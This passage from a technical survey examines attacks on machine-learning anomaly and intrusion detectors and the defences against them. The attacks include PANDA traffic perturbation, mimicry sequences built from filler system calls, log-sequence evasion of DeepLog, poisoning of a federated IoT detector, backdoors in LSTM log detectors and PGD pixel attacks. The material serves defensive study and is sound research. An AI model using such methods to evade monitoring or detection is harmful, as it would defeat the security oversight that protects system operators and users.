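Bunzel and Siwakoti applied this attack to traffic from household devices such as cameras, smart speakers and light bulbs in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). They found that saving the altered traffic as actual packets undid most of the change. Packet timestamps have to be whole microseconds and move forward, and once the timestamps were corrected to meet these rules, the reconstruction error was close to that of the original malicious traffic.

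The formula helps explain this, because with ε at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, it can change a bit of 0 or 1 to 0.5, which is not a valid bit. Every bit also has equal weight in the image. If the 32 bits hold a whole number of microseconds, changing the last bit alters the gap by a microsecond, while changing the first alters it by about 36 minutes. An altered image can therefore be almost the same input to the autoencoder as the original but represent absurd timing. A practical attack would have to optimise over delays that a computer can produce, and score each candidate after converting it back to packets.

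### Second detectors that look for evasion

Bunzel and Siwakoti propose two additional detectors that look for signs of tampering. The first runs on the images and calculates what share of the total reconstruction error falls in the 32 timing columns:

S = error in the timing columns / error in all columns

The first detector raises an alarm when S is at least 0.16. Those columns make up 13.6% of the image, so an evenly spread error would give an S of 0.136, just below the threshold. For cameras, S averaged about 0.04 on unaltered traffic and 0.32 on altered traffic. The second detector is a small autoencoder that takes only the timing bits as input and raises an alarm when it reconstructs them poorly.

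| | Share of error in timing columns | Autoencoder on timing bits |
|---|---|---|
| Windows tested (half of them altered) | 78,116 | 2,684 |
| Altered windows missed | 111 | 19 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 |
| Altered windows caught | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The first detector's overall rate includes some poor results. For one light bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. It also ran on images in memory, most of which could not have been sent as network traffic without further changes. The second detector ran on saved packets, which is more realistic, but conversion to packets had already brought their scores back to roughly the original malicious levels, so the main intrusion detector would probably have caught many of them without it.

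The attack itself is also in doubt, because the paper prints its formula with a plus sign, which raises the reconstruction error, whereas evasion requires lowering it. The paper reports that the error rose as ε increased from 0.1 to 0.5, yet calls 0.5 the best value for evasion. This may be a notation mistake, since the paper defines its anomaly score as the negative of the error. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the alterations would have made the traffic look more anomalous, and catching it would be little evidence about evasion.

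Neither detector was tested against an adaptive attack. Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker does not know about the detectors, and acknowledge that one who did could alter other fields and keep the timing close to normal. Such an attacker could also add S ≤ 0.16 as a constraint in the optimisation. The designers chose to monitor the timing columns because they knew PANDA changes them, so the near-perfect figures apply only to that attack.

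### Searching for a better latent code

Another defence changes how the detector computes its score. An autoencoder's encoder can be unstable, so that a small change to the input produces a very different code and with it a much better reconstruction. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, propose the approximate projection autoencoder, which does not accept the encoder's first answer. It starts from the encoder's code z and improves it by gradient descent before scoring:

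z ← z − α∇L(z)

Here L is the distance between the input and what the decoder builds from z. The network's weights stay fixed during the search.

The idea comes from a guarantee that would hold if the detector could always find the closest point to x among all the outputs the autoencoder can produce, and used the distance e(x) to that point as its score. If an attacker moves x to a point y at most ε away, then by the triangle inequality the output closest to y is at most e(y) + ε from x. No possible output is less than e(x) from x, so e(x) ≤ e(y) + ε. The attacker can therefore lower the score by at most ε.

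The linear autoencoder with three gauges already has this property, because replacing each reading with the mean gives the closest three equal readings. The readings 3, 0 and 0 are 2.45 away from those equal readings, and the alarm stops when the distance falls to 1.22, so an attacker must change the readings by at least 1.22 to evade it. An attacker who can alter only the first gauge must change it by at least 1.5. A nonlinear autoencoder does not guarantee such a minimum, since its error can fall much faster than the input changes.

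The search looks for a better reconstruction of every input, so it lowers the scores of intrusions as well as normal data. If the threshold stayed the same, the detector would miss more intrusions. The defence works only if normal scores fall far enough for the operator to lower the threshold by more than the intrusions' scores have dropped. The guarantee also requires the search to find the closest point, but gradient descent may stop at a worse one. An attacker could look for cases where gradient descent stops early on normal data but succeeds on the intrusion.

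In addition to the search, Goodge and colleagues divide each signal's error by its typical error so that a few poorly reconstructed signals do not dominate the score. They tested on recorded plant data with two attacks. One adds random changes and keeps those that reduce the error. The other follows the gradient of the error, and it harmed the ordinary autoencoder more. Both appear to target the ordinary reconstruction error. An adaptive attacker would calculate the gradient through the search, or run the search after each change to see whether the final score had dropped.

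The guarantee also suits small changes better than it suits the attacks on water systems. Someone who controls a sensor can report any value in its normal range, so the attack is limited much more by the number of compromised sensors than by the size of the change to each. If three false readings make the plant's combined readings match a state that the decoder can produce, even a perfect search gives those readings a low anomaly score.

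### Limiting the damage below the threshold

A defender can also limit what successful evasion achieves. In the example with three gauges, readings of a, 0 and 0 score 2a²/9, so with a threshold of 0.5, a true excess of up to 1.5 at the first gauge goes undetected even without falsification. Lowering the threshold to 0.125 halves that excess to 0.75 but causes more false alarms.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, apply this reasoning to a network that forecasts electricity use 12 hours ahead. The attacker falsifies the meter data that goes into the forecast, and a detector watches for tampering. Harm here means forecast error, which a grid operator would pay for by buying too much or too little power. The attacker tries to

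maximise the forecast error, subject to a detection score ≤ δ

The defender trains the forecaster on the results of such attacks, a form of adversarial training, so that the largest undetected change does less harm. This is the only defence in this group designed from the start against an informed attacker, one who knows the forecaster, the detector and the threshold.

Anand and Pappas compared two detectors, an autoencoder and a simple limit on the size of the prediction error. In a third case, they used no detector and trained a forecaster against attacks with a fixed maximum size. Without an attack, the average forecast error was about 46 kilowatts in all three cases.

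| Limit on the attack | False alarms | Size of attack | Forecast error under attack (kW) | Error per unit of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 to 5 a month | 634 | 225 | 0.35 |
| Size of prediction error | 2 to 3 a year | 236 | 108 | 0.46 |
| Fixed maximum size | – | 397 | 154 | 0.39 |

They judge the forecaster trained with the autoencoder to be the most robust because it has the lowest error per unit of attack, about 10% lower than with a fixed maximum. But an attacker who only has to stay undetected can use the larger attack. By that standard the autoencoder was the worse choice, because it let through enough tampering to cause twice the forecast error, even though it raised more false alarms.

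On other data sets, the benefit of the training was uneven. For river flow, it lowered the error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10, but it lowered the error without an attack further, from 10.62 to 7.35. The forecaster became more accurate in general, but the error added by an attack grew from 1.44 to 2.75.

The attacks in these tests may also have been too weak to show the worst case. The algorithm follows the gradient and stops at the first step that would raise an alarm, although a different direction might allow further damage. Results from a second attack that Anand and Pappas tested, which needs no access to the forecaster, support this. It uses past data to estimate how strongly the forecast responds to its input, then scales the input until the prediction error is just below the detector's limit. Against forecasters without the special training, it caused more error than the gradient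 attack on all three additional data sets. For road traffic in San Francisco, the error was 0.26 compared with 0.07. Anand and Pappas did not report how this simpler attack affects the specially trained forecasters.

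## Attacks on recurrent detectors of system calls, logs and device traffic

An attacker can make a false sensor reading as close to the true one as they like. But log entries and system calls (a program's requests to its operating system) come from fixed lists, so the attacker cannot adjust one slightly and has to add, replace or reorder whole events. A recurrent detector scores each event based on the ones before it, so an attacker who chooses the earlier events can influence the score of a harmful one.

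### Predicting the next event

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) treats a system log as a language with a small vocabulary. It removes the variable parts of each entry, so messages that differ only in a number or a file name become one event type. An LSTM network trained on logs of normal operation then takes the last h event types and gives every type a probability of coming next. With h = 3, a log with the event types 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 gives three training examples: 22, 5, 11 followed by 9; 5, 11, 9 followed by 11; and 11, 9, 11 followed by 26.

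More than one event can be normal at the same point. For example, a program trying to reach another machine may report that it is still waiting or that it has connected. DeepLog therefore ranks the event types by probability and accepts the next event if it is among the k most likely. For each event type, another model checks the values that the software removed and the time since the previous entry. DeepLog raises an alarm if either check fails.

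Du and colleagues report almost 100% detection accuracy on a large log from HDFS, a distributed file system, after training on less than 1% of the entries. They assume that the attacker cannot alter the log or change how programs write to it.

The ranking rule ignores how unlikely an accepted event is. If k is 9, the detector accepts nine event types at every point, even where normal operation produces only one. With 30 event types, about 3.5 billion of the 590 trillion possible sequences of ten events raise no alarm. A random sequence has about a six in a million chance of being one of them, but an attacker with a copy of the network can search these sequences for one that does what they want.

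### Hiding a deletion behind harmless events

Suppose a detector for a file server looks at the last two events and accepts the two likeliest next ones. It has learned these probabilities:

| Last two events | Likeliest next events |
|---|---|
| log out, log in | open 80%, list 15%, delete 1% |
| log in, open | read 70%, close 25%, delete 1% |
| open, close | open 50%, delete 30%, log out 15% |
| close, delete | log out 90%, open 8% |

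An intruder who logs in and immediately deletes a file sets off an alarm, because "delete" is only the third most likely event after a login. Suppose the intruder first opens and closes the file, just to change the context of the deletion. Every event is then among the two most likely, so none raises an alarm. The deletion now looks normal because clean-up jobs on this server often delete a file just after closing it.

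Accepting only the most likely event would stop this intruder, but it would also flag 30% of the normal events that follow "log in, open" and half of those that follow "open, close". A longer window might help, since people may rarely delete files so soon after logging in. But with a three-event window, the intruder could push the login out of the window by opening and closing a second file.

### Mimicry attacks on system-call monitors

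The idea is much older than DeepLog. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) used it against pH, a detector that monitors system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. During training, this kind of detector stores every run of six consecutive calls. It then counts the runs in new traces that it has not stored. One call belongs to up to six runs, so a single misplaced call can produce six anomalies.

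The attacker first takes control of a running program. Exploiting a buffer overrun, a common programming error, can do this without making any system calls, so the detector has nothing to flag. The attacker then chooses which calls the program makes, and can imitate its usual calls and insert harmful ones wherever the detector's stored call sequences allow. The complete trace need not be one that the real program could produce.

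If the harmful calls do not fit into any sequence the detector accepts, the attacker can separate them with calls that have no useful effect, such as reading zero bytes or opening a file that does not exist. Wagner and Soto found that all but one or two system calls can serve as filler. The attacker can also replace a call with another that has the same effect, or split the work between two processes, which many detectors monitor separately.

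An attacker sometimes needs no filler calls. Almost all system-call detectors at the time ignored a call's arguments, so they could not distinguish opening the password file from opening a shared library. The attacker could wait until the program was about to open any file, then substitute the password file's name.

Wagner and Soto used these methods to turn an off-the-shelf exploit into one that pH did not detect. In the same year, Kymie Tan, Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion modified common exploits to escape a system-call detector. Machines with the same software behave similarly, so an attacker without the target's own store of normal runs can collect runs from several such machines and use only those they have in common.

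Wagner and Soto expected their approach to work on neural networks too. To evade a next-event detector, the attacker has to find a sequence that includes the harmful events and in which the detector permits every event, starting from the current context. DeepLog's checks on values and timing would rule out some of these sequences, for instance if the log recorded the name of each opened file. But its assumption about logging fails once the attacker runs their own code inside a program, because the attacker then controls what the program does, and therefore much of what it logs, without changing its source code.

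Mimicry has limits. Taking over the program may itself cause unusual calls, and the program may behave abnormally when it resumes after the attack. Wagner and Soto suggest that an attacker could then crash the program in a way that looks like an ordinary bug.

### Small changes to time series

Numerical data allow a different attack on recurrent detectors, in which every reading changes slightly. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested two methods from image recognition on three detectors. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step like PANDA's, but it changes every reading by the same amount ε and raises the detector's loss. This loss is mostly prediction or reconstruction error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats such steps, 40 times in these tests, and keeps the total change within ε. The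 data had a standard deviation of 1 and ε was 0.1, so the changes were hard to see on a plot.

The white-box attacker calculated the changes from the detector's own gradients, while the black-box attacker used a simpler substitute network. The table shows F1 under PGD, which did more damage than the single-step method in every case.

| Detector and data | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
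| MSCRED (convolutional and recurrent), synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT (graph network), Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, servers | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The third detector, CLMPPCA, combines an LSTM network with a form of PCA and monitored a Korean satellite. White-box PGD multiplied its average prediction error by 5 to 42, depending on the subsystem. The detector's developers reproduced the attacks on the working system. In 2022 the system was offline while they looked for a defence.

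These results are stronger evidence about false alarms than about hidden intrusions. Both methods raise the error, and Tariq and colleagues report that MSCRED and CLMPPCA flagged everything under attack. An intruder would need to lower the error. Tariq and colleagues include this goal in their threat model, but their main experiments do not measure it separately. Zizzo and colleagues provide better evidence on evasion, since their attacks on an LSTM plant detector hid most of the intrusions it had caught.

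Some of the scores are also puzzling. About 1% of the synthetic data is anomalous, so a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.02. Tariq and colleagues report a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.49 for MSCRED. They mention drops to 0% in the abstract, but no F1 in the main results is below 0.49.

### Poisoning a detector that many homes train together

An attacker can also change what a recurrent detector learns to predict. Thien Duc Nguyen and colleagues developed DÏoT for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. It predicts the next packet in a device's traffic. The gateway in each home trains a copy of the model on local traffic and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages the weights from all the homes and returns the shared model. This arrangement, called federated learning, lets the homes train a model together without revealing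 their traffic.

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues showed how to poison such a detector using only compromised devices, without compromising the gateways. The devices add a little attack traffic to their normal traffic. The detector tolerates occasional improbable packets, so it raises no alarm and the gateway includes the attack traffic in its training data. After enough rounds, the shared model predicts the attack packets as normal traffic. Homes without a compromised device also become vulnerable because they receive the same model.

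Averaging the networks' weights dilutes the poison but may not remove it. Suppose a detector treats a packet as normal if its predicted probability is at least 1%. In 20 of 100 homes, a compromised device sends an attack packet 5% of the time in a certain context. Across all the homes, the attack packet follows that context 1% of the time, which is just enough for the detector to treat it as normal. This is only a rough guide, because averaging networks' weights is not the same as averaging their predictions.

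The server cannot easily detect the poisoning because it never receives the traffic, and the poisoned weights come from gateways that follow the training procedure correctly. Nguyen and colleagues reported that their attack also got past existing defences for federated learning. A gateway could inspect its own traffic more closely, but it relies on the detector to recognise attack packets.

### Filtering contributions to a shared model of process launches

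Defences are easier to study in a simpler shared detector. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes experiments by the security company F-Secure on a statistical model, with no recurrent network, that records which programs start which others. Each computer submits its counts of these events to a server, which adds them up.

The score builds on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a occurs as the parent of b with how often this would happen by chance:

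log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Suppose Microsoft Word is the parent in 1% of all launches and the command prompt is the child in 2%. If the two were unrelated, Word would start the command prompt in 0.02% of launches. If the real share is 0.0001%, the pair is 200 times rarer than expected, which is a strong sign of a malicious document. The detector sorts launches into categories by score. The most ordinary 90% go in category 1, the next 9% in category 2, and so on. Category 6 lies within the lowest 0.001%.

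A compromised computer can attack this model by exaggerating how often the target pair occurs, or by reporting many unrelated rare launches, which lowers the thresholds between categories and makes the target look less extreme. In one example with a target in category 6, exaggerating the pair's count took 1,630 extra launches, while reporting unrelated launches took 60,862. A third attack uses negative counts, which the server can simply reject.

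F-Secure's researchers first tried to make the addition more robust, using data from 3,149 computers. Scaling every computer's contribution to the same total did not stop a single attacker from exaggerating a pair. Discarding the highest 10% of the counts for each pair also failed. At most five honest computers reported any of the target pairs, so the attacker's count made six at most, and 10% of six is less than one, so nothing was discarded. Taking the median worked. For example, if four honest computers report 1, 1, 2 and 3 launches and the attacker reports 1,630, the median is 2.

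The median fails when there are more attackers than honest computers that report the pair. If five attackers share the same 1,630 launches equally, the nine reports have a median of 326. In the experiments, five attackers defeated the median for four of the five target pairs, and ten defeated it for all five. The median also did not stop the attack with unrelated launches, since often only the attacker reported them. Even without an attack, the median changed the categories of many ordinary pairs so much that Patel considers it unsuitable in practice.

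The alternative is to discard suspicious contributions before adding them up. F-Secure's filter, itself an anomaly detector, describes each contribution by 18 features, such as the share of launches in each rare category. It fits an ellipse-shaped boundary, called an elliptic envelope, around contributions from computers assumed to be honest.

The defense caught all 1,000 poisoned contributions in every test of a single attacker's methods. When the researchers split the exaggerated launches among as many as 50 computers, it missed only one contribution across all five pairs. AUROR, an older method that separates contributions into two clusters, caught between 87% and 100% of those that exaggerated a pair, but it missed more than half in two of the distributed attacks.

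The filter's false alarms are harder to judge. In the first test, about 85% of the contributions it discarded were poisoned. Nearly a third of all contributions were poisoned, which implies that the filter discarded roughly 8% of the honest ones. At that rate, if only one of the 3,149 contributions had been poisoned, the filter would still have discarded about 250 honest ones.

In a three-month live trial, the filter discarded only 0.05% to 0.2% of more than 40,000 daily contributions. The researchers had made it much less sensitive for this trial by setting it to treat 0.1% of its training examples as outliers instead of 5%. The trial included no simulated poisoning, so the near-perfect detection and the low false-alarm rate come from different versions of the filter. The researchers also did not test the filter against an attacker who knows the 18 features and keeps each one within its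 normal range.

The method may not transfer easily to DÏoT, because a change in a network's weights does not show which packets caused it, whereas a change in launch counts directly identifies the programs involved.

### Backdoors that depend on the rest of the sequence

Cheng and Yuan planted a backdoor in a Deep SVDD detector that uses an LSTM to turn a sequence of 40 log entries into one vector. The backdoor makes the detector ignore six positions in the sequence. The other 34 entries, in their usual order, act as the trigger.

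The attacker adds two terms to the training objective:

L′ = L_SVDD + α‖c_v − c‖ − βI

Here c is the centre of the ordinary sequences, c_v is the centre of the variants, and I estimates how much information each variant's vector carries about its original. The first added term moves the variants as a group towards c, where they have the most room to move before crossing the boundary. The second keeps each variant close to its original. Cheng and Yuan tested removing each term separately but not both together, so it is unclear how well an attacker could do with poisoned data alone.

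In Cheng and Yuan's results, how well the backdoor works depends on both the detector and the number of abnormal entries. The table gives the share of the attacker's sequences that each model classified as normal. OC4Seq extends Deep SVDD by also scoring shorter stretches within each sequence.

| Detector and log | One abnormal entry: clean | One: backdoored | Six abnormal entries: clean | Six: backdoored |
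|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, BlueGene/L | 98.5% | 98.6% | 40.9% | 87.0% |
| Deep SVDD, Thunderbird | 99.9% | 100% | 14.2% | 87.0% |
| OC4Seq, BlueGene/L | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 82.4% |
| OC4Seq, Thunderbird | 80.2% | 94.7% | 0% | 11.5% |

Deep SVDD may miss a single abnormal entry even without a backdoor, because one entry in 40 may move the sequence's vector too little to cross the boundary. A next-event detector scores every entry separately, so it doesn't have this particular weakness.

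The backdoor largely failed with OC4Seq on Thunderbird, where the model rejected 88.5% of the sequences with six abnormal entries. The backdoor was also easier to notice there, because the model's detection rate for ordinary anomalies fell from 82.8% to 70.6%. Scoring shorter stretches may have helped the model resist the backdoor, since abnormal entries make up more of a short stretch than of the whole sequence. But it did not help on BlueGene/L.

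The trigger is also hard to produce, because the attacker has to make the system log one of the 50 sequences used to create the variants, with abnormal entries only in the positions that the network ignores. On a busy machine, entries from other programs could break the pattern. Cheng and Yuan did not test any defences, leaving that to future work.

### Reducing sequences to critical behaviour units

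One defence against filler is to remove it before the detector reads the sequence. In *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025) look for short series of calls that serve one purpose, such as opening, reading and closing a file. They call these behaviour units and keep the ones that best distinguish malicious from harmless software.

The system searches each new sequence for these critical units, whose calls must appear in the right order but can have others between them. It keeps the calls that belong to a complete unit and discards the rest. In an example from the paper, the critical units are D–C–H, B–G–A and D–F, and the sequence is D, E, B, G, E, C, H, A. Only the first two units are present, so the system removes both Es, leaving D, B, G, C, H, A. A transformer, a type of neural network that compares all parts of a sequence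 with one another, then classifies what remains.

The model is a supervised classifier, although the paper calls this anomaly detection. It is trained on labelled examples of malicious and harmless software, and choosing the critical units also requires the labels.

Zhan and colleagues tested it on calls recorded from Android apps in 2019. The attack used a generative network to produce fragments that looked like harmless behaviour, then inserted them at random positions in malicious sequences. The table shows F1 when the inserted calls reached 5% and 40%.

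| Method | 5% | 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 0.961 | 0.753 |
| DeepLog after reduction to critical units | 0.961 | 0.870 |
| Merging calls with similar functions | 0.964 | 0.826 |
| Replacing each sequence with the nearest generated one | 0.944 | 0.826 |
| Training on attacked sequences | 0.964 | 0.850 |
| Counting critical events, ignoring their order (GuardOL) | 0.933 | 0.911 |
| Critical units with the transformer | 0.971 | 0.923 |

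Filler mainly made the classifiers miss malware. At 40% filler, DeepLog's recall fell from 99% to 61%, while its precision stayed at 99%. Reducing the sequences to critical units recovered about half of the F1 that DeepLog had lost. The paper describes its DeepLog baseline only as an LSTM network that learns behaviour patterns, so, unlike the original DeepLog, it may have learned from more than normal data.

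In Zhan and colleagues' Android results, GuardOL's F1 fell by 0.022 as the amount of filler grew, while their own method's fell by 0.048, although they state that theirs fell the least. GuardOL's F1 was lower throughout. GuardOL used the critical calls that the new method had identified, so choosing those calls may provide most of the protection. This is plausible because inserting filler changes the order and context of harmful calls but does not reduce their number.

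They also tested the method on ADFA-LD, a standard set of Linux system-call traces, and compared it with the four other defences. As filler increased from 5% to 40%, the method's F1 fell by about 10%, roughly twice as much as on Android, but remained the highest of the five.

Changes in software over time hurt the method more than filler did. When the researchers trained it on apps from 2013 and tested it on apps from the next four years, its average F1 was 0.719, compared with 0.691 for the best older method. These tests judged whole apps instead of separate sequences, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in the table. The results still suggest that the list of critical units would need regular updates.

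The attacker in these experiments did not take the defence into account. An attacker who knew about the critical units could use complete harmless units as filler, and the system would keep any that were on its list. They could also replace one call in a harmful unit with an equivalent, as Wagner and Soto described. The system would then fail to find the unit and would discard its remaining calls. Zhan and colleagues argue that their method can identify such replacements, but they only tested inserted calls.

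A detector trained only on normal data has no malicious examples to use in choosing critical units. If the log records arguments and results, its operator could still remove calls that do nothing, such as a read of zero bytes. That would remove the simplest filler, but not the opening and closing of a file in the file-server example, which looks the same as a program checking that a file exists.

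## Pixel attacks on image anomaly detectors, and defences with guarantees

Unlike a log entry, a pixel can be changed slightly, and a photograph gives an attacker hundreds of thousands of colour values to change. Factories use image anomaly detectors to inspect products such as circuit boards and bottles. Small changes to the picture of a cracked bottle can bring its anomaly score below the threshold, and similar changes to the picture of an intact bottle can set off a false alarm.

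### How small changes add up

Most studies limit how much the attacker can change each colour value. With a limit of 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108. The size of the largest single change is called the ℓ∞ norm.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated method that Tariq and colleagues used on time series. For a detector with anomaly score s, each step is

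xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + y·α·sign(∇s(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and y is +1 for a normal image and −1 for a defective one. The operation Π moves any value past the limit back to the limit. After each step the attacker recalculates the gradient, because the best direction may have changed.

The attack works because many tiny effects add up. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels has 602,112 values. Suppose each value is scaled from 0 to 1, and moving any one of them by its full range would change the score by only 0.0001. Moving all of them by 8/255 in the right directions would then change the score by about 1.9.

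Researchers usually attack both normal and defective test images, so the AUROC can fall far below the 50% expected from chance. If normal images score 2, defective ones score 5 and the attack can shift any score by 2, the normal images rise to 4 and the defective ones drop to 3. Every defective image then scores below every normal one, and the AUROC is zero. An attacker who could alter only the defective images would lower them to 3, still above the normal images at 2. Attacked AUROC therefore overstates the harm from someone who alters only defective images to get faulty goods past inspection.

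The attacker must also be able to alter the picture between the camera and the detector. An attacker with that access could often substitute a stored picture of a good item, much like replaying old sensor readings. Keeping the change small matters mainly if people or other software also check the picture.

### Why normal images are not enough for adversarial training

Adversarial training is a common defence for image classifiers. In each round, it attacks the training images and trains the model on the results:

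minimise the average of max ℓ(x + δ, y) over the training images, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is the largest loss ℓ that an attacker can cause within the limit ε. In a two-class problem, attacked examples from the two classes constrain the boundary from both sides. A one-class detector has no anomalies to attack during training, so attacked examples constrain the boundary only from the normal side.

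Adversarial training on normal data alone can make evasion easier. Suppose normal images lie between 0 and 1 on a line, a real defect lies at 2, and the attacker can move any image by up to 0.4. Adversarial training requires a boundary of at least 1.4, so that an attacked normal image stays inside. But training could also put the boundary at 1.8, and the attacker could then hide the defect by moving it to 1.6. A boundary at 1.1 would have caught it.

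Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, adapted several existing detectors to adversarial training and found that the detectors remained highly vulnerable. They attribute this to the lack of anomalies in the training data. They also blame the design of detectors that create artificial anomalies only among a network's internal features, which means the feature extractor never trains on an anomalous image.

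### Cleaning the code and training the autoencoder

In 2022, Shao-Yuan Lo and colleagues proposed PrincipaLS, an early defence that cleans the autoencoder's latent code and leaves the training data unchanged. It learns the main directions in which the codes of normal images vary and keeps only the part of a new code that lies along them. An attack that pushes the code in other directions then has less effect on the rebuilt image. Cleaning can also help detect anomalies that have not been attacked, because the image rebuilt from the cleaned code should look more normal and so differ more from the defective input.

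PrincipaLS restricts the latent code to a learned pattern, unlike the latent-code search of Goodge and colleagues. An attacker who knows the pattern can look for changes along the directions it keeps.

ARAE, which Mohammadreza Salehi and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies adversarial training to the autoencoder. It searches for a small change to a normal image that moves the image's code as far as possible, then trains the encoder to give both versions similar codes. This encourages the network to rely on larger features instead of fine pixel patterns. But the training uses only normal images, so it doesn't directly prevent the autoencoder from also reconstructing an attacked anomaly well.

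### Making anomalies to train on

If no real anomalies are available, the defender can make artificial ones. In the example on the line, an artificial anomaly at 2, attacked during training, would force the boundary to lie between 1.4 and 1.6. One at 10 would allow a boundary anywhere up to 9.6, so the detector could miss a defect at 2. Artificial anomalies therefore have to lie close to the normal data. RODEO, a 2024 method by Hossein Mirzaei and colleagues, produces such anomalies with a text-guided image generator.

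PatchGuard makes artificial defects by damaging normal pictures. An existing image classifier identifies the areas that matter most to its predictions, both in the picture and in slightly altered copies, and PatchGuard multiplies the resulting maps to find the object. It then picks a point on the object, draws a rotated rectangle around that point, with sides of 5% to 30% of the picture's width and height, and strongly distorts the area inside. Because the location of the damage is known, PatchGuard also has a mask showing which pixels are defective.

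The detector is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. It trains on normal pictures, damaged ones and attacked versions of both, and learns to score each patch. The table gives the image AUROC that Nafez and colleagues measured without an attack and under 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255. The four data sets contain photographs of industrial products.

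| Detector | MVTec-AD | VisA | BTAD | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (compares patches with stored normal ones) | 99.1% / 3.9% | 95.1% / 1.7% | 96.9% / 2.4% | 91.3% / 6.8% |
| GLASS (makes artificial anomalies) | 99.9% / 6.7% | 98.8% / 7.2% | 97.4% / 8.3% | 99.6% / 9.1% |
| PrincipaLS | 63.8% / 10.6% | 58.9% / 9.3% | 60.1% / 7.8% | 71.9% / 15.7% |
| RODEO | 61.5% / 4.9% | 63.1% / 3.8% | 60.0% / 5.8% | 68.8% / 7.4% |
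| PatchGuard | 88.1% / 71.1% | 88.5% / 74.3% | 85.3% / 82.1% | 85.4% / 68.6% |

GLASS shows that artificial anomalies alone do not make a detector robust. PatchGuard combines them with adversarial training, and its clean AUROC on MVTec-AD is about 12 points lower than that of GLASS. The figures for PrincipaLS and RODEO come from a competitor's tests, and both methods performed poorly on these detailed photographs even without an attack. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the two ideas work on the simpler images common in earlier research.

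PatchGuard also trains the network to use information from more of the other patches when it processes each patch. Nafez and colleagues found that attacks did less damage on brain scans where the network spread its attention more widely. They add a mathematical argument, but it gives an upper limit on the change an attacker needs, and a guarantee would require a lower limit. Only experiments therefore support PatchGuard's robustness, which may depend on how closely real defects resemble distorted rectangles.

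### Defending a detector built from four pictures

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, study a detector that needs only one to eight normal images, rather than the full training set that PatchGuard needs. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network already trained on a large image collection, without changing its weights. DINOv2 turns each of the 1,024 patches in an image into a list of 384 numbers. The detector measures the distance from each list to the nearest list from the normal reference images. The image's score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, which come from about ten patches.

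This detector is hard to attack with gradients, because a tiny change to a patch can switch which stored patch is nearest. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network on 50 further normal images to predict the distance to the nearest stored patch, and used that network's gradients to attack the detector. With four reference images and 20 PGD steps at 8/255, AUROC fell from 97.5% to 25.8% on MVTec-AD, from 91.2% to 24.9% on VisA and from 78.7% to 32.1% on MPDD.

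Their defence has two parts. The first scores eight views of the picture, seven of them shifted randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction, and takes the median score at each location. An attack tuned to one division into patches should work less well when the patches start somewhere else. The second part, the "purifier", uses the earlier idea of cleaning the code. It is a small network that learns to restore the original features of noisy and attacked reference pictures while leaving clean features unchanged.

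On MVTec-AD, the AUROC under attack was 78.4% with the purifier alone, 53.7% with the shifts alone, and 76.2% with both, though the combination was much better at locating the defect. AUROC under attack also rose with the number of reference pictures, from 65.1% with one to 82.6% with eight.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

The standard attack in these tests calculates gradients without including the shifts or the purifier. The tests therefore measure how well the defended detector resists an attack designed for the undefended one. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a defence can appear to work only because it deprives the attacker of useful gradients, even though harmful changes still exist and a better search can find them.

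Khan and Krawczyk's adaptive attack accounts for both the random shifting and cropping and the purifier. At each step, it averages the gradient over ten random shifts so that the change to the image works for most of them. Shifting and cropping has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation instead. It calculates the gradient through the purifier directly. The table gives image AUROC for the defended detector with four reference pictures and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

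| Data set | No attack | Single-step attack | Standard PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 73.3% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 61.6% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

On MVTec-AD, the defended detector scores 26.2 points above chance under the standard attack and 17.1 points above chance under the adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. The adaptive attack therefore removes about a third of the apparent protection.

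On the adaptive figure, Khan and Krawczyk's few-shot method does slightly worse than PatchGuard on MVTec-AD, with an attacked AUROC of 67.1% against the 68.3% they report from rerunning PatchGuard. The adaptive figure is a fairer comparison than their 76.2% because PatchGuard has no separate cleaning stage, and ordinary PGD already calculates gradients through the whole detector. Nafez and colleagues' own result for PatchGuard was higher, at 71.1% under 1,000 steps. The few-shot method still needs considerably less data.

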